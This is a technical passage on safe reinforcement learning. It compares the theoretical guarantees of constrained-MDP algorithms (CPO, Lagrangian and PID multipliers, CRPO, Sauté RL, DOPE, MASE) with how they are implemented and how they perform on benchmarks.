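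The reason this prevents cancellation is easiest to see without estimation error. In each episode, the agent's policy scores $V_r^{\pi_k}(\rho) - C[v_k]_+$, so it gets no credit for staying below the budget. The best feasible policy scores at least $P^*$. Because the multiplier can jump between episodes, the agent uses a learning algorithm designed for rewards that change arbitrarily. Its total score is within some $B$ of order $\sqrt{K}$ of what any fixed policy would get, so

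$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(P^* - V_r^{\pi_k}(\rho) + C[v_k]_+\right) \le B.$$

From the tangent argument for the zero duality gap, overspending by $v_k$ raises the reward above $P^*$ by at most $\lambda^* v_k$, where $\lambda^* \le H/m$. Substituting this gives

$$(C - \lambda^*)\sum_{k=1}^{K}[v_k]_+ \le B.$$

Because $C$ exceeds $\lambda^*$ by at least $1/m$, the positive violations sum to at most $mB$. But the algorithm requires $m$ as an input, and a designer who overestimates it may set the penalty too low.

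### Guarantees for the last policy

Many proofs are about a mixture, which picks one of the training policies at random at the start of each episode. In the four-episode example, the mixture has an expected cost of exactly 25 and is feasible, but two of its four members are not. A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy rather than to a mixture.

Müller and colleagues prove such a guarantee too. When the algorithm can evaluate policies exactly, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates to bring both the reward shortfall and the violation within $\varepsilon$. When it has to learn from data, their analysis implies that it needs about $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes. In September 2026, Tran and colleagues reduced this to $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for tabular problems. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring all other factors, that is a reduction from $10^{14}$ episodes to $10^6$. The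 known lower bound is $\varepsilon^{-2}$, or 100 episodes.

The improvement comes mainly from the range allowed for the multiplier, which Tran and colleagues keep fixed. In the 2024 proof, the upper end of this range grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the stabilising terms must be as small as $\varepsilon^2$. With a fixed range, the terms can be of order $\varepsilon$, and the method settles faster.

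### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Relaxed feasibility allows the returned policy to violate the constraint slightly. The policy's reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of $P^*$ and its expected cost at most $\xi + \varepsilon$. Strict feasibility has the same reward condition but requires an expected cost of at most $\xi$. In both cases the conditions must hold with high probability.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove bounds for both when the agent knows the rewards and costs but has to learn the transitions by acting. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the numbers of episodes are

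$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}.$$

The relaxed bound matches the lower bound for learning without constraints, so the constraint requires almost no extra data if a small violation is tolerated. The strict bound matches a lower bound for agents that can query a simulator in any state. Online learning needs at least as much data, because an agent with a simulator could use it to run any online algorithm.

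The extra factor $H^2/m^2$ comes from a safety margin. To guarantee zero violation, the algorithm uses a tighter budget, $\xi - \Delta$. Following the safest policy with probability $\Delta/m$ and the best feasible policy otherwise meets this budget and loses at most $H\Delta/m$ in reward. The largest margin that keeps this bound on the loss within $\varepsilon/2$ is $\Delta = m\varepsilon/(2H)$. The agent must then estimate costs to within about $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\Delta$ in the relaxed bound gives the strict bound, up to a constant factor.

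For 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the maximum return is 50. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the formulas give these orders of magnitude.

| Requirement | Episodes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 125 million | 6.25 billion |
| Strict, margin $m = 5$ | 12.5 billion | 625 billion |
| Strict, margin $m = 1$ | 312.5 billion | 15.6 trillion |

In the strict case with a margin of 5, $\Delta$ is only 0.05. The bounds cover only episodes of interaction, but the computation is also heavy. In the relaxed case, the algorithm runs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^4$ planning rounds before each episode, which is about 6 million here.

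Strict feasibility doesn't make training safe. Liu and colleagues return a mixture of all the training policies and bound the signed sum of violations during training. The mixture's expected cost can be within the budget even though many training episodes were unsafe.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent with no prior knowledge of the costs can't be guaranteed to be safe from its first episode. Suppose one of two actions costs 1 and the other 0, the budget for expected cost is 0.4, and the agent doesn't know which action is which. If it takes the left action with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ if the left action is the harmful one and $1-p$ if the right action is. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so every policy exceeds the budget in at least one of the two cases.

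Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, therefore assume that the agent starts with a safe baseline policy whose expected cost $\xi_b$ is known and below the budget. The baseline can be poor at the task. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent follows the baseline and records what happens.
2. After that, before each episode, it estimates the reward, cost and transition probabilities for every state and action, with a margin of error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits.
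3. It adds the margins of error to the estimated costs. This is the pessimistic part.
4. It adds a larger multiple of these margins to the estimated rewards, which makes unfamiliar actions attractive.
5. From all the transition probabilities consistent with the data, it chooses the most favourable ones, together with the policy that earns the most adjusted reward while keeping the adjusted cost within the budget.
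6. It follows that policy for one episode and updates its estimates.

For example, suppose an action has an estimated cost of 0.2 with a margin of error of 0.1. Leaving aside uncertainty about transitions, the agent treats the cost as 0.3. With $H = 50$ steps, a budget of $\xi = 25$ and a baseline cost of $\xi_b = 5$, it also multiplies the margin by $3H/(\xi - \xi_b) = 7.5$ and adds the result, 0.75, to the action's reward. Without such a bonus, the higher cost estimate could keep the agent from trying actions it needs to learn about.

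The policy's real cost may be higher than its cost under the favourable transitions chosen, but the adjusted costs include an allowance $e_k$ for this. The policy's expected cost under the chosen transitions is at most $\xi - e_k$, and switching to the true transitions raises it by at most $e_k$, so its true expected cost is within the budget $\xi$.

The baseline provides safe data at the start and ensures that the problem in step 5 eventually has a solution. Once the agent's uncertainty about the baseline is smaller than the slack $\xi - \xi_b$, at least the baseline passes the pessimistic test. This takes on the order of $S^2AH^4/(\xi-\xi_b)^2$ episodes. In the 100-state example, that is about 1.6 billion episodes for a baseline cost of 5 and 25 billion for a baseline cost of 20.

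Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses is safe and its regret is of order

$$\frac{SH^3}{\xi-\xi_b}\sqrt{AK}.$$

DOPE was tested on small problems, including one where a device must keep a media buffer from running empty while using a fast connection for an average of at most five steps out of ten. DOPE never violated the constraint, while the optimistic linear-programming method from 2020 violated it substantially. OptPess-LP, an earlier method that combines optimism with pessimism, was also safe, but it kept to the baseline for so long that its regret was much higher than DOPE's.

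### Linear and low-rank models

All the bounds that contain $S$ are useless when the states are camera images. A linear constrained MDP replaces the table with a list of $d$ features for each state and action, and assumes that

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle.$$

The agent knows the features $\phi$ but not the weights $\mu$. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Rewards and costs are also linear in the features. Experience in one state now helps the agent predict what will happen in others, so the bounds depend on $d$ instead of $S$.

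*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares results of this kind. Among the linear methods it lists, those by Amani and colleagues and by Kitamura and colleagues have no positive violations, but they assume some prior knowledge of what is safe. The linear methods without this assumption have positive violations of order $\sqrt{K}$. Structure reduces the amount of data needed, but avoiding violations still requires a safe starting point.

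A low-rank model has the same equation, but the agent has to learn the features. Zhou and colleagues do this by maximum likelihood, choosing the features that make the observed transitions most probable. The agent must try a wide range of actions to learn good features, so Zhou and colleagues distinguish the return policy, which the algorithm outputs, from the execution policy, which includes the exploratory actions.

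| Quantity | Return policy | Execution policy |
|---|---|---|
| Signed violation | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{3/4}$ |
| Positive violation | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{7/8}$ |

The better rates in the middle column require uniformly random exploratory actions throughout learning, but leave out the losses from those actions. The right-hand column is more relevant for a real robot, since collisions during exploration do damage too. After 100 million rounds, a total of $K^{7/8}$ averages 0.1 per round, where the whole return is at most 1. These figures also exclude other factors and some of the steps the agent takes to reach the states it samples. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees don't imply safety in each episode.

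Tran and colleagues extend last-iterate guarantees to linear models and to more general classes of functions. Their result allows the policy class to be imperfect, but the final error then includes a term of order

$$\frac{H^{5/3}}{m^{1/3}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}$ measures how far each policy update falls short of the ideal one. More data doesn't reduce this term. With 50 steps, a margin of 5 and $\varepsilon_{\text{act}} = 0.001$, it is about 40 out of a maximum return of 50, so the guarantee needs an extremely accurate policy update to be informative.

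### Assumptions that neural networks break

Deep reinforcement learning violates several assumptions of these proofs at once:

- **Reliable margins of error.** The tabular methods calculate them from the number of visits to each state and action. An agent with camera input may never see exactly the same state twice, and a neural network's own estimate of its uncertainty has no comparable guarantee.
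- **A class of functions that contains the truth.** Zhou and colleagues assume a finite set of candidate models that includes the correct one. For general function classes, Tran and colleagues require that the class can represent the expected result of one more step for every possible value function. Nobody can check this for a typical network and task.
- **Accurate optimisation.** Many of the algorithms solve a planning problem or evaluate a policy fully before each episode. Deep algorithms take a few noisy gradient steps on a problem that isn't convex.
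- **Knowledge about safety.** The inputs may include the Slater margin, or a safe policy and its exact expected cost. In a new environment, the designer often has neither.
- **Mixtures of policies.** A guarantee for the mixture doesn't carry over to the last network, which is usually the only one a designer keeps.

Tran and colleagues leave neural actor-critic methods to future work. Zhou and colleagues ran a neural version of their algorithm on a Safety Gym task, but that version only approximates the method they analyse.

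## What deep algorithms keep of the proofs

Neural safe-learning algorithms often start from a theorem and then approximate the steps that a network can't carry out exactly. How much of the theorem still holds depends on which steps are approximated. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is a good first case because its bound applies to any class of policies, including neural networks, and to every update during training. Few results for tabular problems apply to such general policy classes or to every update.

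### The bound behind CPO

Before an update, the agent has data only from its present policy $\pi_k$, so it can't directly measure the cost of a candidate policy $\pi$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, estimate it from the cost advantage $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$. This is the extra future cost the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ from the start. The estimate, called a surrogate, is

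$$\tilde V_c(\pi) = V_c^{\pi_k}(\rho) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right].$$

It would be exact if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. In fact different actions lead to different states, and the error grows with the distance between the policies. Achiam and colleagues measure that distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Their theorem bounds the error using the average KL divergence and

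$$\epsilon = \max_s \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\right|,$$

the largest change in expected cost that the new action probabilities cause in any state.

An algorithm could keep every policy feasible, provided the first one was, by adding the largest possible error to the surrogate and keeping the total within the budget. But its steps would be tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a policy that is one unit below its budget, the KL divergence could be at most about 0.0000005, which is 20,000 times smaller than the usual 0.01.

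CPO therefore drops the error term. It maximises the estimated reward subject to $\tilde V_c(\pi) \le \xi$ and an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$. The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the present one for the estimates to be usable. The price is a possible violation:

$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}(\rho) \;\le\; \xi + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

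The algebra is correct, and the excess doesn't build up across updates, because each update measures the current cost again. But the coefficient is large, about 1,400 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If costs lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so for a budget of 25 the bound rules out nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.054. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues set budgets between 0.1 and 10 and used $\gamma = 0.995$, which raises the coefficient to about 5,600.

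$\epsilon$ also shrinks when the update is small, but not enough to make the permitted excess small. Suppose the KL limit of 0.01 holds in every state, not only on average, and no action changes the expected future cost by more than 1. Then $\epsilon$ is at most 0.14 and, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted excess is still about 200, or twice the largest possible cost. Reducing it to 1 would take a KL limit about 200 times smaller.

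So the proposition is true, but at normal settings it guarantees almost nothing about safety. The paper promises "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in its abstract, and in its review of earlier work it goes further and claims a guarantee of constraint satisfaction throughout training. CPO's own update doesn't justify that stronger claim, though the cautious update would.

### From the bound to the code

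Even this loose bound assumes that the agent solves the trust-region problem exactly. The published algorithm does the following instead:

1. It collects a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps with the present policy and replaces every expectation by a sample average.
2. It trains two critics, networks that predict future reward and future cost, and computes the advantages from their predictions.
3. It replaces the reward and cost surrogates by straight-line approximations in the network's parameters, and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. This simpler problem has an explicit solution when there is one constraint.
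4. It shortens the proposed step until the estimated constraints hold (a backtracking line search).
5. If the simplified problem has no solution, it ignores reward and takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.

The line search corrects some of the problems introduced in step 3, but it checks estimated costs, while the proposition concerns true costs, so errors in the critics can go undetected. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to change how the algorithm computes cost advantages, because the original setting overestimated the policy's effect on cost and led to unsafe steps. The proposition does not cover the recovery step, which the agent needs when its policy is so far over budget that no nearby policy looks feasible.

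Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin that is not derived from the bound. An additional network predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and the algorithm adds this probability to the cost.

In tests of CPO, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to its limit. A primal-dual method with the same kind of trust region usually met the limit in the end too, but exceeded it by more during training. In one task, the four-legged robot trained with this method stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. CPO avoids this delay by computing a new multiplier at every update.

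Most of these curves show the cost with the margin included, averaged over five or ten training runs. In a separate test on the original cost, CPO was nearly within budget without the margin, and the margin removed most of the remaining excess. CPO therefore exceeded the budget by far less than its bound allows, so the bound can't explain how closely it kept to the budget.

### Making the multiplier react faster

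PPO-Lagrangian combines a learned Lagrange multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that discourages large policy changes with a simpler rule than a KL limit. Its theoretical basis is the zero duality gap and proofs that the alternating update converges if the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that many policies may therefore violate the constraint during training before the penalty takes full effect. Practical versions also depart from the proofs by only partly optimising the policy before each multiplier update.

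Stooke and colleagues explain the resulting oscillations with control theory. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and this is why the multiplier lags behind the policy. Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. With $e_k$ for the excess over the budget at update $k$, the new multiplier is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, D_k\}.$$

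$I_k$ is the running sum of excesses, kept at zero or above. $D_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients. Suppose the excess falls by 5 at each update, with $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0$.

| Excess over the budget | Multiplier, integral term only | Multiplier with $K_P = 0.02$ added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
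| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| −5 | 0.10 | 0 |

The proportional term makes the penalty strong at the start and lets it fall as soon as the violation shrinks. Stooke and colleagues show that, in continuous time, learning with a multiplier behaves like a spring with friction, and that the proportional term adds friction. The system is certain to settle only if the total friction is positive in every direction, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. They leave a rigorous analysis to later work. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the new terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

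Sootla and colleagues saw no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe oscillations and frequent violations with both. They replace PID with a controller that rejects disturbances, and report up to 74 percent fewer violations and up to 67 percent lower average cost. These are best-case figures, so the typical gain is presumably smaller.

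The multiplier's starting value matters too. In the tests in *CSPO* (2026), a high value often made PPO-Lagrangian overcautious, while a low one could lead to long violations or oscillating costs. Convergence proofs concern the long run, so they give the designer little help with either choice.

### CRPO's theorem and its experiments

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) does not use a multiplier. The agent estimates its cost before each update. If the estimate is within the budget plus a tolerance $\eta$, the agent takes a step that increases reward. Otherwise, it takes a step that only reduces cost. It can therefore return to increasing reward without waiting for a multiplier to fall.

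For tabular problems, Xu and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates both the shortfall in reward and the violation are at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}.$$

This holds with high probability over the learning process, and on average for a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. Each of these policies passed individually, so the average doesn't rely on cautious policies to offset unsafe ones, as it may in a mixture of all the training policies. The theorem doesn't limit the cost of policies that failed the check, so it covers the output policy but not training. With 100 states, 10 actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing the error to 1 takes about a billion updates, ignoring constants.

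A second theorem covers a neural network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and adds an error of order $m^{-1/8}/(1-\gamma)^{2.5}$, which more training doesn't reduce. Ignoring constants, this error is over 50,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a width of 128, while the largest possible discounted cost is 100. Reducing the error to 1 would take a width of $10^{40}$.

The theorem uses natural policy gradient steps of a prescribed size. The experiments instead updated networks with two hidden layers of 128 units using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained method on which CPO builds. Xu and colleagues argue that similar results should hold for TRPO. They also fixed the tolerance at 0.5, so the permitted violation never goes to zero, whereas in the tabular theorem the tolerance shrinks as $T$ grows.

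In ten runs on two classic control problems, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, CRPO brought its costs below their limits faster than a tuned primal-dual method did, and then kept them close to the limits. CRPO's results changed little over a wide range of tolerances, while the primal-dual method was very sensitive to its step size. Both problems are much simpler than the robot benchmarks.

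### Sauté RL during training

Sauté RL's almost-sure safety guarantee holds for an optimal policy when the penalty for exceeding the safety budget is infinite. The code uses a finite penalty and trains a network that may be far from optimal.

Experiments can partly show how much this matters. Sootla and colleagues recorded the costs of several methods during training on Car Goal, a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car drives to a target past hazards. They report two quantiles as well as the mean, so readers can see the bad episodes.

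| Method | Mean cost | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier with a CVaR limit | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté RL | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The task scores were all between 2.7 and 3.0, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so Sauté RL achieved its lower cost with little loss in task score. The PID multiplier had a lower mean cost than the unconstrained agent but a worse 99 percent quantile, so it would look like an improvement if judged by the mean alone.

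Sauté RL had a mean cost of 0.22, and at most 1 percent of episodes had any cost, so those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22. This is a problem if the designer wanted an almost-sure limit during training, which the theorem does not guarantee.

The table also isn't a fair ranking of the algorithms. CPO and the ordinary multiplier methods limit the average cost, and don't push costs lower once that average is within the budget. Part of Sauté RL's advantage therefore comes from its stricter formulation. In another environment, a simulated arm called Reacher, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

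### Where guarantees and software meet

The survey by Wachi and colleagues records which algorithms have a safety guarantee, for the final policy or during training, and which are in shared software libraries. The table below gives counts of its entries. The column on training leaves out offline methods because they don't act while they learn.

| Formulation | Entries | Final policy guaranteed safe | Online training guaranteed safe | In a shared library |
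|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | 22 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint chance constraint | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expected per-step cost | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Almost-sure per-step cost, fixed threshold | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Almost-sure per-step cost, time-varying threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

None of the 17 entries with a guarantee for online training is in a shared library. Most have public code of their own, but someone has to adapt it to each new task. Of the 15 entries in a library, only four have a guarantee for the final policy: CRPO, Sauté RL, its companion Simmer RL, and CVPO. Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for CPO, which seems the right reading of its bound.

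A "yes" in this table means that a theorem exists under some assumptions, but the theorem may not apply to the library version. CRPO, for example, counts as guaranteed even though Xu and colleagues' experiments depart from the theorem. DOPE, the tabular method that starts from a known safe policy, is the only entry with a training guarantee under expected cumulative cost.

The pattern probably reflects what each kind of method needs. A library can offer PPO-Lagrangian for any environment that returns a reward and a cost. Methods that are safe during training typically also need a safe starting policy, a model or some known structure, and a standard interface doesn't supply these.

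### What the benchmarks measured

In Ray and colleagues' 2019 Safety Gym comparison, simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat CPO, although only CPO had a bound for every update. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with more types of robot, gave a similar ranking. Lagrangian methods were safest overall, while CPO and its relatives kept their reward high but were less safe, especially on robots with many joints. On robot arms, however, Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward.

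Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) study the multiplier in much more detail in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, four about navigation and four about running below a speed limit. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best fixed value with an ordinary learned multiplier and a PID-controlled one at two cost limits. They ran each configuration ten times for 35 million steps each, making 2,480 runs in total. The costs are averages over the last 5 percent of training.

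| Multiplier | Average cost within the limit | Largest excess, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 9 of 16 settings | 27% (506 against 400) |
| Ordinary learned multiplier | 12 of 16 settings | 11% (27.8 against 25) |
| PID-controlled multiplier | 9 of 16 settings | 175% (27.5 against 10) |

The ordinary multiplier performed well here, and its four failures were small. The PID result is harder to interpret because Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of coefficients, with the derivative term set to zero. No method was best in every test, and even within a single task the best method could change with the limit.

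Spoor and colleagues trace this to the shape of the trade-off between reward and cost. In one navigation task, reward drops steeply if the cost limit falls below about 20 but hardly changes above that. A test at the usual limit of 25 would miss the range where reward drops. They therefore recommend testing every algorithm at several limits.

Robots moving past obstacles are also a narrow sample of safety problems. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) contains nine tasks from operations research, including scheduling a chemical plant, running a power grid and managing a supply chain. In the unit commitment task, the agent decides at each step which generators to switch on and how much each should produce. Once switched on or off, a generator must stay that way for a minimum time, and it can change its output only gradually, so one decision restricts many later ones.

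Ramanujam and colleagues ran several on-policy algorithms from the OmniSafe library on these tasks. Some were tractable, but others exposed what they call fundamental limitations of current methods. This is not very surprising, because many of the constraints are hard limits on each step, whereas most of OmniSafe's algorithms limit an average total. The tasks also mix on-off choices with continuous quantities, and an action can contain up to 272 numbers.

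In some of these environments, part of the cost measures how far the agent's request was from what was possible, rather than damage. If the agent in a plant-scheduling task asks for a batch larger than the stock allows, the software reduces the batch and adds a cost for the difference. An agent with a high cost might therefore still run a plant safely if the real control system made the same corrections.

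### Guarantees as design guides

A defender of deep methods could reply that nobody should read these theorems as certificates. On this view, a proof tells the designer what to build. CPO's analysis suggests keeping updates small, CRPO's supports switching to cost reduction as soon as the limit is exceeded, and Sauté RL's suggests showing the agent its remaining budget. Tuned methods then often satisfy the constraint anyway. The ordinary multiplier did so in three quarters of Spoor and colleagues' settings, and a method that uses diffusion models as policies met its limit in every task in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026). (The paper takes this as a sign that training converged to the constrained optimum, but an agent can be within its budget and still earn much less than it could.)

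Small updates are useful even though CPO's bound is not. But the results for CPO and PID control show that the theory has not reliably predicted which method will be safest in practice.

"Satisfies the constraint" also usually means that the average over several runs is within the limit. In one of Spoor and colleagues' navigation tasks, the PID-controlled multiplier had an average cost of 24.9 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 8.4 across ten runs. This is listed as a success in the table, but if the costs were spread symmetrically around the average, about half the runs exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the real one. If the spread stayed the same, a training limit of about 17 would put the average one standard deviation below the real limit, and roughly one run in six would still exceed the real limit, assuming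 a normal distribution.

This may be acceptable for a policy trained in a simulator, because the designer can test each finished network on fresh episodes and deploy one that passes. The test does not detect errors in the simulator, but unlike most of the theorems, it applies to the network that will be deployed.

The reply is much weaker for training on a real system, because tuning itself takes training runs. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs per task, or almost 9 billion steps, to map the effect of the multiplier. Many of those runs used multipliers too low to keep the agent within its limit. In a real reactor, each of these runs would have involved unsafe operation, so a designer who has to avoid that needs some assurance before the first run.

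## MASE, a safe-exploration method with a proved and a practical version

MASE, a "meta-algorithm for safe exploration", is designed to keep an agent safe from its first run onward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep ones. Wachi and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2023 as a solution to the generalised safe exploration problem, in which the cost at each step must stay within a threshold $b_h$ that the agent learns only at that step. The designer has to supply a model that estimates costs and an algorithm that maximises reward. Wachi and colleagues provide two versions of this pair, one that they can analyse and one that can control simulated robots.

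### The loop

The agent doesn't know the cost function in advance. From its data, it computes an estimated cost $\hat c(s,a)$ and an error bound $\Gamma(s,a)$, which the paper calls an uncertainty quantifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true cost is within $\Gamma$ of the estimate for every state and action. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action whose upper estimate is within the threshold, so that $\min\{1,\; \hat c(s_h,a) + \Gamma(s_h,a)\} \le b_h$. The cap of 1 is there because no cost exceeds 1.
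2. It observes the reward, the cost, the next state and the new threshold.
3. If at least one action passes the same test in the new state, it continues.
4. If no action passes, it makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the starting state. It also replaces the reward for the step that led there with a penalty of $-p\,/\min_a \Gamma(s_{h+1},a)$, where $p$ is a positive constant.
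5. After the episode, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the recorded rewards and penalties. The agent updates its cost estimates and recalculates the old penalties.

For example, suppose a reactor's cost is its temperature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5 at every step. The controller has three valve settings.

| Valve setting | Estimated cost | Error bound | Upper estimate | Passes |
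|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | yes |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | yes |
| High | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | no |

The high setting has a lower estimated cost than the medium one, but the controller has rarely tried it, so its true cost could be much higher. The controller chooses medium, and the reactor heats up. In the new state, the low setting has an estimated cost of 0.45 with an error bound of 0.10, and the other settings have higher estimates and wider bounds. Every upper estimate exceeds 0.5, so the controller shuts the reactor down and records a penalty of $-p/0.1 = -10p$ for having chosen the medium setting.

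The penalty depends on how uncertain the controller's estimates are. Suppose data from similar states later reduce the low setting's error bound to 0.04 without changing its estimate, so that its upper estimate is 0.49. The shutdown was then unnecessary, and the controller restores the original reward. If the new data instead give an estimate of 0.55 with an error bound of 0.02, the shutdown was right, and the penalty grows to $-50p$.

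### What the guarantees assume

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, MASE never breaks the constraint, even during training. The agent takes only actions whose upper estimate is within the threshold, and it stops if there are none. The guarantee therefore depends only on a valid error bound and a stop that always works.

A second theorem, on reward, also needs a safety margin. It assumes that the best policy keeps its cost at least $\zeta$ below the threshold at every step. Once $\Gamma$ is at most $\zeta/2$ everywhere, an upper estimate exceeds the true cost by at most $\zeta$, so all the best policy's actions pass the test. If the penalty is also large enough for a single stop to make the whole return negative, the best policy for the penalised problem is the same as for the constrained one. This requires

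$$p > \frac{\zeta\, V_{\max}}{2\gamma^{H}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 1,000 steps and a margin of 0.1, $p$ has to be at least 116,000 or so, again because of discounting.

MASE requires the best policy to have a margin, while the Slater condition requires only that some policy have one. Wachi and colleagues nevertheless call their requirement mild and compare it to the Slater condition. The robot that makes two trips with a budget of one shortcut doesn't meet MASE's requirement, because its best plan takes a shortcut that uses up all of the remaining budget.

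The emergency stop is a much stronger assumption, because it must work from every state, with certainty and without causing harm. MASE needs it because its filter checks only the cost of the present action, so the agent can enter a state that is safe but not feasible, like the car that is too close to the wall to brake in time. If only contact with the wall has a cost, the filter allows every action until the last moment. A designer could instead base the cost on the stopping distance, but would then have to work out the feasible states in advance.

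*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 review, interprets the stop as human intervention. Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural because asking for help is usually better than causing harm, but they also list it as a major limitation in remote or hazardous places. Wendl, As and colleagues object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that the stop can effectively "stop time" at any state.

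Stopping can also be dangerous. A humanoid robot running fast can't simply freeze, and forcing it to stop upright may be worse than a controlled fall. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a policy to bring a simulated humanoid to a stable stand. They tested it from 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, and it succeeded from 96.4 percent of them. It became less reliable at speeds above 2 to 3 metres per second. In another test, they triggered the stop near the most dangerous moment of 59 movement clips. For the hardest clips, all 30 attempts failed. Their system therefore estimates whether a stop is still possible and, if not, switches to a policy for falling, whereas MASE has no such alternative.

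The error bound must be valid, but also tight enough for some action to pass. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent has no data. The error bound is then so wide that no action passes in the starting state, and stopping only returns the agent to that state, so it stays safe but never learns anything. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) deals with this by assuming that the agent starts in a set of states it knows to be safe. MASE needs similar knowledge about at least one action, but its listed assumptions don't include it.

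### The version with proofs

GLM-MASE estimates costs with a generalised linear model. Each state-action pair has a list of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$, and its cost is $f(\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle)$, where $f$ is known and the agent has to learn the weights $\theta$. For example, $f$ can be a logistic curve, or $f(x)=x$, which gives a linear model. The value function of the best policy must have the same form and use the same features.

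The error bound is

$$\Gamma(s,a) = C\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top},$$

where the sum covers the states and actions seen so far and $C$ is a constant that depends on $d$, $f$ and $\delta$. The bound is small for features like those the agent has often seen. If there is a single feature that always equals 1, it is $C/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ observations.

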